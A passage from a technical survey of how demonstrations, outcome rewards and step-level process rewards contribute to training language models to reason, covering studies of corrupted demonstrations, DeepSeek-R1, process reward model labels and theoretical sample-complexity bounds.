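Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, studied a model ten times as large, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training on 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 56.7%. To find out what the model was learning, they took 4,618 correct solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and corrupted them before training. One variant used 4,618 solutions with wrong final answers. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks, including the AIME.

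| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Correct | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 13.3% | 49.5% |
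| All steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 10.0% | 44.5% |

A step here is a passage of reasoning that ends at a self-check or a change of direction. Shuffling these passages eliminated the entire gain, even though none were removed. The resulting model began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

Some of these differences are small. The AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between 40% and 30% is three problems. A solution with a wrong final answer may also have mostly sound steps. The random digits are a harsher test of content, and the model still performed well with many digits replaced, though not with all of them replaced.

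Given these results, it is harder for a step reward to replace the demonstrations, which taught the model when to turn back from a dead end without anyone having to score that decision. A reward for correctness gives no extra credit for turning back, but a reward based on advantage does if turning back improves the chance of success.

The 17,000 demonstrations may not have taught the models to solve problems that were previously out of reach. Li and colleagues also let the untrained models attempt each problem repeatedly and counted the best attempt. On OlympiadBench, models trained on the demonstrations did about as well with one attempt as the untrained ones did with 2 to 16, so correct solutions were already common enough for reinforcement learning to find. The weaker Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained very little from the demonstrations.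 When a model is that weak, 17,000 demonstrations may not be enough either.

The wrong kind of demonstration can do harm. When Li and colleagues used short, conventional solutions instead of long ones, accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. DeepSeek-AI left demonstrations out of R1-Zero for a related reason, arguing that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

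### DeepSeek-R1 with and without demonstrations

R1-Zero shows how far a strong policy can get without demonstrations in post-training, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports what happened when its developers added them. The resulting model, also called DeepSeek-R1, began from the same pre-trained model as R1-Zero. It was trained to imitate first the rewritten R1-Zero solutions (the "cold start") and later the 800,000 examples, with reinforcement learning after each round. The table gives scores on two mathematics competitions, a programming benchmark and a test of following instructions.

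| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| after 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| after the final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

After the cold start alone, the model was 19 points behind R1-Zero on the AIME, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small number of demonstrations. The finished model beat R1-Zero by only two points on the AIME and scored nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad (CNMO). Its clear gains were in programming and following instructions. DeepSeek-AI says the cold start was mainly a product design choice. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and users prefer reasoning in a natural first-person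 voice.

For competition mathematics, then, this policy needed hardly any demonstrations in post-training, but it had already been trained on plenty of worked solutions. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the pre-training text contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and says the reasoning in it enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some web pages in the pre-training text also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. At the pre-trained model's AIME success rate of 15.6%, all 16 rollouts in a group fail only about 7% of the time.

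A smaller policy gives reinforcement learning less ability to build on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts a comparison from the R1 project. R1's developers trained models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on R1's 800,000 examples, a technique called distillation, and separately ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. They concluded that a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning might not match one trained by distillation. A likely reason is that R1's solutions contain steps that a smaller model would rarely find by itself. But distillation requires a stronger model, and R1 got much of its ability from reinforcement learning.

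### How much exposure is enough

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pre-trained on, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built small models and controlled their entire training. Each model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems with worked solutions. The number of operations set a problem's difficulty, and a program could check every step. They report pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, counting an attempt as correct only if every step is.

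One experiment varied difficulty. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, followed by GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges.

- On problems from the pre-training range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The policy became more reliable at things it could already do.
- Training on 11 to 14 operations, where the policy sometimes succeeded, raised pass@128 on problems beyond the pre-training range by up to 42%. This included problems with 15 to 20 operations, harder than any it had trained on.
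- Training on 17 to 20 operations, where the policy almost never succeeded, left the reward flat.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the "edge of competence". The formula for groups without a signal predicts much the same pattern.

Another experiment varied subject matter. Pre-training included problems about zoo animals at every level of difficulty, but problems about schools only in the simplest form, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both subjects equally. The models failed to learn the harder school problems when the simple ones made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, but at 1% they learned even those with 20 operations.

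In a corpus of this size, one per cent can amount to 100 million tokens. The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. A similar share of simple solutions had not been enough, but in a related experiment 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered the full range of difficulty and so included a small number of long solutions. The skill then carried over even if reinforcement learning included no school problems.

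All of this "exposure" consists of worked solutions, so the experiments measure how many demonstrations a policy needs before reinforcement learning can take over. For these models, the developer had supplied the demonstrations earlier.

Developers can also supply demonstrations between pre-training and reinforcement learning, in a stage called mid-training. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between imitating solutions with mostly 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on the same range. They estimated that one reinforcement-learning problem with six rollouts takes as much computation as imitating about 20,000 tokens. Using 20% of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best first-try accuracy on 11 to 14 operations, while 80% gave the best on 15 to 20. In their main comparison, a mixture beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest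 problems. But with more computation, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on those problems, so computation could make up for the missing demonstrations on that measure.

Because the program knew every correct step, Zhang and colleagues could also test a step reward free of labelling errors. A mixture of 20% outcome reward and 80% step reward raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4 to 5% over the outcome reward alone. They trained these policies only on problems with 11 to 14 operations, where the outcome reward already worked. They did not test whether a perfect step reward could make training succeed on 17 to 20 operations, or on school problems the policy had hardly seen.

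### Does reinforcement learning select or create?

If reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the policy can already produce, any other solutions must come from demonstrations or pre-training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* says it is unresolved whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way, and suggests that the answer depends on how close the starting model is to solving the task. Work from later in 2026 supports both sides.

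Two papers suggest that reinforcement learning selects among outputs the model could already produce. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models token by token before and after reinforcement learning. Training changed the preferred token at only 1 to 4% of positions, and the new choice had ranked second on average in the original model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the distribution of outputs but not the network's internal representation of arithmetic errors.

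*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This is weak evidence about hard problems, because the original model had a 23.5% chance of solving one of these on a single try. The paper also reports that 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy in another run from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

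*Select and Improve* (2026) shows that demonstrations can supply the strategies a model later chooses between. Its models learned from demonstrations of forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or both, with one strategy per problem. Models that had seen only one strategy came close to 100% on the type of problem that suited it, and stayed between 55% and 65% on the other type. Reinforcement learning quickly taught the model that had seen both to match the strategy to the problem, but it did not give the other models the strategy they lacked.

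*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports evidence that training can create new abilities. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts. It also stopped solving others that it could solve before, and these losses increasingly offset the gains, so the total score can fall even when the model has gained new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still holds that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the starting distribution contains.

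Researchers disagree partly because they use different thresholds for deciding which problems a model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that all 1,024 attempts in a test will fail, making the problem look unsolvable. Small changes can also add up. In the five-move example, each correct move might be the policy's second choice, so a token-by-token comparison would find only a few modest changes, even though together they make a solution that appeared once in 100,000 rollouts the usual one. The sampling limit applies to each update separately, and each update changes what the policy samples.

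In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on strings of symbols. It learned simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and on the harder problems the rule-by-rule solution was too long to fit. The pre-trained model solved none of the 16 problems at either of the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

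The policy did this by combining rules. For example, it learned to reduce "bae" directly to "a" instead of writing "bc" first. These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 updates and overtook the simple rules at around 12,500. Most of the training problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, so the policy could earn rewards long before it needed a shortcut. However, the difficulty came from the length limit, and the experiment doesn't show that the policy couldn't have found the answers if it had been allowed to write more.

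Imitating the policy's own successful rollouts worked less well than GRPO. A successful rollout can contain an invalid shortcut, which imitation copies. GRPO also learns from failed rollouts, so if the shortcut appears in one of four successful rollouts and three of four failed ones, GRPO makes it less probable.

The pre-training data mattered here too. The policy reliably developed shortcuts only if that data contained chains of consecutive reductions. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the total share of reductions the same but scattered them, the policy did not develop the shortcuts. As with the shuffled demonstrations, much of the benefit came from the order of the steps.

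They then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. Because they had replaced the names of the logical operations with unfamiliar tokens, they first had to teach the model by demonstration how to remove one operation at a time. The demonstrations contained none of the shortcuts that the longer circuits required, and the model rarely solved those circuits even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it was tested at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits per level and 16 attempts per circuit, and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits respectively. Every solution used at least one valid shortcut. Neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had required one of the shortcuts, but the model applied it correctly on seven of the nine test circuits where it was relevant.

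## Where step labels come from and what they add

A process reward model learns from data what a good step looks like. A developer who collects no demonstrations for the policy may therefore end up collecting equally expensive data for the reward model. Whether the developer saves anything depends on where the step labels come from.

### Human raters

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, the data set behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by having people rate solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for competition problems. The 800,000 labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid step that is a poor idea. Training used the labels only up to the first mistake.

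A reward model learns little from solutions with obvious mistakes, so the researchers retrained theirs several times while collecting labels and gave raters solutions that it scored highly despite a wrong final answer. Nearly all of these contained at least one step that the model had scored incorrectly. In a later simulation, one label selected this way was about as useful as 2.6 selected at random.

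Human labels contain errors too. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that raters had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time to qualify, which leaves room for many mistakes. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), puts the share of wrong labels at 5 to 8%.

Lightman and colleagues used the finished reward model to pick one of 100 solutions to each question from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams. It picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The comparison between the two reward models was not fair, because the outcome model had trained on different solutions and about ten times as many of them.

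The researchers used their large process reward model in place of human raters to supervise much smaller models, because a controlled comparison with human raters would have cost too much. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and trained three reward models on the same solutions. One was trained on the large model's label for every step, another on its label for each solution as a whole, and the third only on a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every data size, and whole-solution labels beat answer checks.

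People can reasonably disagree about which of the two outcome-trained models is the right baseline. One was trained by checking final answers, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues suspect that their test problems exaggerate this weakness. They prefer the other model, which was trained on whole-solution verdicts, but invite readers to decide. However, those verdicts came from a model trained on human step labels, which a developer with only outcome data wouldn't have. For mathematics, answer checking is therefore the more realistic alternative to step labels. Where answers are hard to check, a person judging a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labeling the steps takes little extra work.

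Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that both kinds of supervision gave similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They did not train the policy with their reward model, so their experiment shows that step labels help to choose among solutions but does not test whether the labels can replace demonstrations.

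### Sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the raters with sampled continuations. Pisano and Navigli describe it as scoring each step by the fraction of continuations that succeed. The data set contains about 445,000 solutions, and building it required reference answers and a great deal of sampling.

These labels measure value, so they can be wrong about correctness in two ways. A wrong step can be labeled correct (a false positive), typically because the sampling model corrects it later, and a correct step can be labeled wrong (a false negative) because the model fails afterwards. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human ones from PRM800K. Across seven sampling models, with eight continuations per step, the two kinds of label agreed on only 61 to 67% of steps.

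A general sampling model with 32 billion parameters reached 63% agreement, lower than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. A likely reason is that a stronger model fails less often after a correct step but also repairs more wrong ones. When Xie and colleagues had another model identify continuations that explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

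The error rate also depends on which solutions are labelled. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) measured 87% accuracy for sampled continuations on grade-school problems and 76% on competition problems, though on hand-labelled samples of only 30 and 56 examples. PRM800K is probably harder because its creators looked for convincing mistakes.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team drew one lesson from these errors that a step can be wrong even when a model can still reach the right answer from it. The team therefore added a second language model to judge the steps directly and double-check the labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) take the same lesson as a starting point in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*.

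Pisano and Navigli's tests show how much the labels matter. The three reward models below all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. The test is ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which the first error, if any, is known. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a flawless one, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

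| Source of labels | First error found, MATH problems | Flawless solutions accepted, MATH problems | F1, average of four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 20.0% | 96.8% | 30.4 |
| PRM800K | 60.8% | 74.4% | 60.6 |
| Qwen team | 68.0% | 90.4% | 73.5 |

The model trained on Math-Shepherd accepts almost everything, as expected from labels with many false positives. The Qwen team trained its model on about three times as many solutions as Math-Shepherd contains, so the second judge may not account for all of the difference.

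### Stronger models as judges

Developers can also skip the sampling and ask a strong model to label each step. On ProcessBench, Fan and colleagues measured F1 scores of about 79 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, and 87.9 for o1-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on a stronger model's judgements scored 74.3.

Only the budget for running the judge limits the number of labels. Labels are typically wrong where the judge overlooks something, and a reward model trained on them will tend to overlook the same things.

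When a model labels the steps, the data requirement is less visible, but somebody still had to assemble the data that taught the model to recognise good reasoning. A model that can judge every step of a solution can usually write solutions too, so the developer could have asked it for demonstrations instead. Step labels are better than demonstrations here only if judging steps takes less work than writing solutions, or if the policy learns more from having its own attempts corrected.

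### Reference solutions

Rizvi and colleagues' method, SPARE, gives a language model both the policy's attempt and a worked reference solution. In a single response, the model matches each step of the attempt to the relevant parts of the reference, explains its verdict, and labels the step as correct or incorrect. SPARE used about 4,600 tokens per solution, compared with 10,600 for labelling with sampled continuations. The researchers trained reward models on about 40,000 labelled solutions for each of their two maths datasets.

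SPARE's labels were about as accurate as those from sampled continuations, but they had the opposite errors. SPARE rarely rejected correct steps but accepted many wrong ones. Sampled continuations caught most wrong steps but rejected many correct ones, perhaps because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used for sampling in this experiment often failed after a sound step. A reward model trained on SPARE's labels was very lenient. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, it accepted 91.6% of flawless solutions but found the first error in only 6.1% of flawed ones.

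Rizvi and colleagues say that the reference solutions are the same ones developers use for imitation. The method therefore needs no new demonstrations, but it still depends on existing ones. The researchers also tested what the labels add once a policy has imitated the references. They trained the policy to prefer better solutions to worse ones, choosing the pairs either by final answer alone or by final answer and step labels. Adding step labels raised accuracy by a further 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points on the four data sets.

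In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report a much larger gain from step rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. Training used 7,473 problems, five rollouts per problem, and 580 updates. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The step reward was the share of the rollout's steps whose result matched a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty for rollouts more than 1.5 times as long as that solution. Mixed rewards were weighted averages of the two.

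| Reward | Test accuracy | Logically valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training, direct answer | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% step, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not measured |
| 50% step, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not measured |
| 90% step, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Step only | 63.7% | 22% |

The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems, so a ten-point gap is much too large to come from the choice of problems. Luck in training could still explain part of the gap, because they ran each condition only once. The comparison with the untrained model is less informative, since that model answered without writing out any steps.

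On a sample of 45 problems, Palandye and colleagues found that the policy trained only on step rewards had the fewest valid solutions and was furthest from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average against 3.6 with the outcome reward. Its solutions repeated steps and contained contradictions. Their abstract reports the opposite, that step rewards also produced more valid reasoning and solutions closer to the reference length. The 90% mixture had the most valid solutions and lost less than three points of accuracy.

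The 10% mixture did worse than either pure reward, and the reason is unclear. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict. GRPO's normalization also changes the effect of the mixing weight. If all five answers to a problem are wrong, the outcome part is the same for every rollout and cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales the remaining differences up to full size, so on those problems a 10% step reward acts exactly like a 100% one. However, the result comes from a single run and may be due to chance.

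The study can't show that step rewards make demonstrations unnecessary, because its program needed a worked solution to each of the 7,473 problems before it could score a step. The reward also shares a weakness of imitation, since a rollout that solves the baker problem by dividing first would match only one of the reference solution's three results. The study doesn't include the natural control, a policy that imitates the same 7,473 solutions.

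### Planning problems

Pisano and Navigli take their labels from a planning program. They describe puzzles and transport tasks in a formal language that specifies what each action requires and what it changes. The program samples actions at random and rates each of them from 0 to 1:

- 0 for an action that the rules don't allow
- 0.25 for one that makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 for one that has to be undone later
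- 0.75 for a detour
- 1 for an action on a shortest route

Templates then turn the actions into English sentences. The resulting data set has about 985,000 steps from 14,700 problems in 11 domains, and generating it required no language model.

These ratings combine correctness with progress, and they are exact within the formal task. But the wording of the planning data is stiff and unlike a language model's reasoning, so Pisano and Navigli added the data to existing collections. Adding it to Math-Shepherd raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0, and adding it to PRM800K raised the score from 60.6 to 62.9. The Qwen team's reward model improved only from 73.5 to 73.6 after further training on the planning data. Gains were larger outside mathematics, where the PRM800K model improved from 27.6 to 33.5 on questions in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

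Planning comes closer than any other source of step labels to removing the need for collected data, because people only have to write the rules of each domain. But a planner that can rate every action can also produce a complete optimal plan, so it could generate demonstrations wherever it generates step labels.

### Rewards without step labels

A reward model can also learn to score steps from labels on whole solutions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* does this by defining the outcome reward as a comparison between two language models,

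$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training makes $r(y)$ high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones. Since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, and adding up the terms in a step gives that step's score. If $\pi_\phi$ gives a step a probability of 0.30 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it 0.10, the step scores $\beta \log 3$, or about $1.1\beta$.

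This implicit reward model beat a Math-Shepherd-style baseline while using less than 1/38 of the training data, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further. A later method, PRIME, uses such rewards to train policies.

But a reward model can judge whole solutions well without crediting the right steps. Fan and colleagues trained implicit reward models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested them on ProcessBench. The F1 score was 26.7 with 3,200 labelled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. Without extra training, the same Qwen model scored 63.8 when prompted to check the steps.

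Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, published in May 2026, do without outcome labels as well. They insert a plus sign after each step that they suppose to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and then look up how probable a language model finds these marks. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

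$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose a rollout for the baker problem begins with 4 × 6 = 24 and then 24 − 15 = 11. If the model gives the first step a plus with probability 0.95 and the second a minus with probability 0.70, a first error at step 2 scores log 0.95 + log 0.70 = −0.41. A first error at step 1 scores log 0.05 = −3.0, so step 2 is the more plausible location of the first error.

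Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions together in one long text, where the marked solutions at the beginning serve as examples for the later ones. They then train a reward model to find the error positions with the highest joint score. This score can become very high when every solution is marked as having its error at the same position, whether or not there is an error there, so they had to add a correction.

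The scoring model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, averaged 37 on ProcessBench when it marked solutions one at a time, and the trained reward model averaged 48. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a reward model of the same design on PRM800K's human labels. When picking the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised model chose correctly 60.1% of the time and the supervised one 60.0%. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the test hardly separates good reward models from bad ones. All nine supervised models in it scored between 60.0 and 60.8%.

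The more relevant test used the rewards to train policies. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored about four points higher on average when trained with the unsupervised reward than when trained with a check of final answers.

The labels are unsupervised, but the method still relies on some human judgement. The training solutions came from PRM800K, whose creators had selected many of them with a reward model trained on human labels. The scoring model had learned to tell plausible steps from implausible ones through human text and instruction tuning, though Gadetsky and colleagues say that the tuning involved no step labels. Their method extracts knowledge that the scoring model already has, so it will presumably do worst on reasoning that the model doesn't understand.

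### Step judgement as a by-product

Fan and colleagues developed TIPS, a method that gets far better step labels from outcomes. A language model examines a solution in writing, labels each step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on this prediction, but GRPO reinforces the entire response, so careful checking becomes more common if it leads to better predictions.

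Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, above every other trained reward model in the comparison. The gain depended on the model examining each solution in writing before labelling it. When Fan and colleagues had a related model output only the labels, it gained 0.7 points after one pass through the data, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first.

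They also prove a bound on how much the written examination must reveal about the steps. Let $Z$ be the examination, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $R$ what the model can tell before it starts writing, and $P_e$ its error rate when predicting outcomes. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is how many bits of information the examination contains about the steps. $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before writing, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty from the remaining errors, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain for someone who knew every step label. If the outcome starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the model errs 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave only 0.10 bits of uncertainty, the examination must contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps.

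Each term corresponds to a way the method can fail. If a model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, the first term is small and nothing forces the model to check them. Fan and colleagues saw signs of this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outcome predictions improved quickly while its step labels got worse after an early peak. The last term matters for agents, because an agent may fail by never taking a necessary action, even if every action it did take was sound. On a benchmark for agents, the share of correctly located first errors rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

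The outcome labels took little effort to obtain, but the method works best on a model that already reasons carefully in writing, so the total effort includes that model's earlier training.

### How much outcome data can teach in theory

Jia and colleagues, whose theorem on advantages concerns how to build a step reward, also ask how many solutions a learner needs if it sees only outcomes. Their procedure starts with $N$ solutions from a fixed policy, each with its total reward. It fits a step reward $\hat r$ so that the step scores in each solution add up to that total as closely as possible. Any algorithm that requires step rewards can then use $\hat r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the predicted and true expected rewards of a policy $\pi$ satisfy

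$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_r(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\mathcal R$ is a set of candidate rewards that must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. If the other quantities stay the same, doubling the number of steps requires at most eight times as many solutions. Researchers had generally expected learning from outcomes to get exponentially harder with length. Jia and colleagues conclude that it is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in $H$.

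$C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient from the theorem on advantages, a ratio that is large if $\pi$ often takes a step that is rare in the data. For example, suppose the data come from random play of a board game with ten moves and two options at each move. If the position after each move is the same whichever option a player took, every step occurs in half the games, and the coefficient is at most 2. There are 1,024 possible complete games, so a bound that required coverage of complete games would have a coefficient of up to 1,024. The theorem's main achievement is to replace the larger number with the smaller one.

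For text, this advantage disappears because different openings never lead to the same position. The guarantee for learning from step rewards depends on the same coefficient, so learning from outcomes is still no worse in this sense. But both guarantees become too loose for a developer to work out how much data to collect.

Guo's thesis, from May 2026, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It states that for solutions with $n$ steps, a learner with outcome labels needs more examples than a learner with step labels by a factor of order

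$$\frac{n}{\ln n}$$

which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The condition, which Guo calls chain non-redundancy, is that two models can produce the same distribution of final answers while differing in their intermediate steps. Two pupils may be right equally often, for instance, although one tends to slip in subtraction and the other in division. Final answers alone don't show which is which. In an experiment on competition problems with 14.3 steps on average, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8, where the formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after an adjustment for wrong labels.

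The two results are compatible, as Guo also notes, because Jia and colleagues allow any polynomial factor and $n/\ln n$ is smaller than $n$. Jia and colleagues count the solutions needed to find a good policy, provided the data cover the relevant steps, whereas Guo counts the labelled solutions needed to train a verifier. Guo argues that the saving carries over to policies trained with step rewards, but the measured ratio is for a verifier.

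The proof supports the factor of 6.7 less strongly than the experiment does. According to the theorem, the error is at most $d\,n\ln(T/n)/T$ with step labels and at least $d\,n\ln T/T$ without them, where $T$ is the number of examples and $d$ measures how complex the models are. With $n = 20$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the bounds differ by a factor of only 1.35. The factor of 6.7 has to come from a separate argument about how many samples it takes to find one hidden faulty step.

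Even if the ratio is right, it compares numbers of solutions, and each solution with step labels requires up to $n$ judgements. For 20 steps, a learner would need 6.7 times fewer solutions but up to about three times as many labels. In mathematics, where a program can check a final answer with very little compute, step labels could easily be the worse choice.

Outcome rewards may also already provide some of the benefit of step rewards, because GRPO contains the hidden step reward that Sullivan and Koller identified, which in effect estimates value from sampled continuations. Their proof assumes that every token counts equally in the loss and that each batch of rollouts is used for only one update. Once a rollout diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens receive only the outcome reward.

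The hidden reward is flawed because the number of rollouts that share an opening affects how strongly training acts on that opening. If two of three rollouts with the same opening fail, GRPO can make the opening less probable even though the third succeeded. Sullivan and Koller changed the loss to compensate for this imbalance, and their models reached peak accuracy in about half the training time, without step labels or a reward model. An experiment testing whether explicit step rewards speed up learning should therefore compare them with a version of GRPO that makes good use of the step information it already has.

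## How much training data step rewards have saved

Two projects from 2025 report large savings in training data. ReasonRAG, a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, trained on about 5,000 questions and scored higher than a rival trained on 90,000. PRIME, a training method for mathematics and programming, produced a model that beat an established one using about 10% as much data. In both cases the step reward explains only part of the saving, and other researchers have managed with even less data and no step reward.

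### 5,000 questions against 90,000

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a search query, read the retrieved passages, and then either search again or answer. The models learned from an outcome reward alone, without demonstrations of searching. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a competing system, ReasonRAG, for the same task with step-level comparisons.

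In the comparison, ReasonRAG and Search-R1 both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On average across five question-answering benchmarks, ReasonRAG gave the exact reference answer 34.4% of the time and Search-R1 32.8%. On a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, ReasonRAG averaged 42.3 and Search-R1 40.7.

ReasonRAG's step labels came from a tree search over 9,000 questions. For each question, GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, tried out different next steps, such as a search query, a piece of evidence to extract, or a final answer. The search program favoured branches that had scored well but still tried neglected ones. It scored a partial solution by

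$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the correctness of continuation $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $n_i$ is the number of steps it takes, and $\alpha$ is a number no greater than 1 that makes long routes worth less. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, a correct answer after three steps is worth 0.73 and one after five steps 0.59.

Finishing every partial solution several times would have been slow, so a language model that could see the reference answer scored them instead. One question was which of two films, *Il Coraggio* or *Shark Monroe*, had the director who died later. An attempt containing only a lookup of *Il Coraggio*'s director scored 15, partly because it didn't cover the other film. A complete, correct attempt that began with the same lookup scored 88. The judge was evidently measuring how much of the work was done, not correctness or value. This may do little harm,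 since alternative next steps from the same point follow the same amount of completed work.

Filtering left 4,603 questions and 13,289 pairs, each with a better and a worse step. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better step in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The policy generates no rollouts during this training.

Besides the reward and the number of questions, at least four things differed between the two systems:

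- Search-R1 learned from its own rollouts through PPO, an older relative of GRPO. ReasonRAG learned from a fixed set of pairs.
- GPT-4o wrote the steps that ReasonRAG learned from, while Search-R1 had to find good steps itself.
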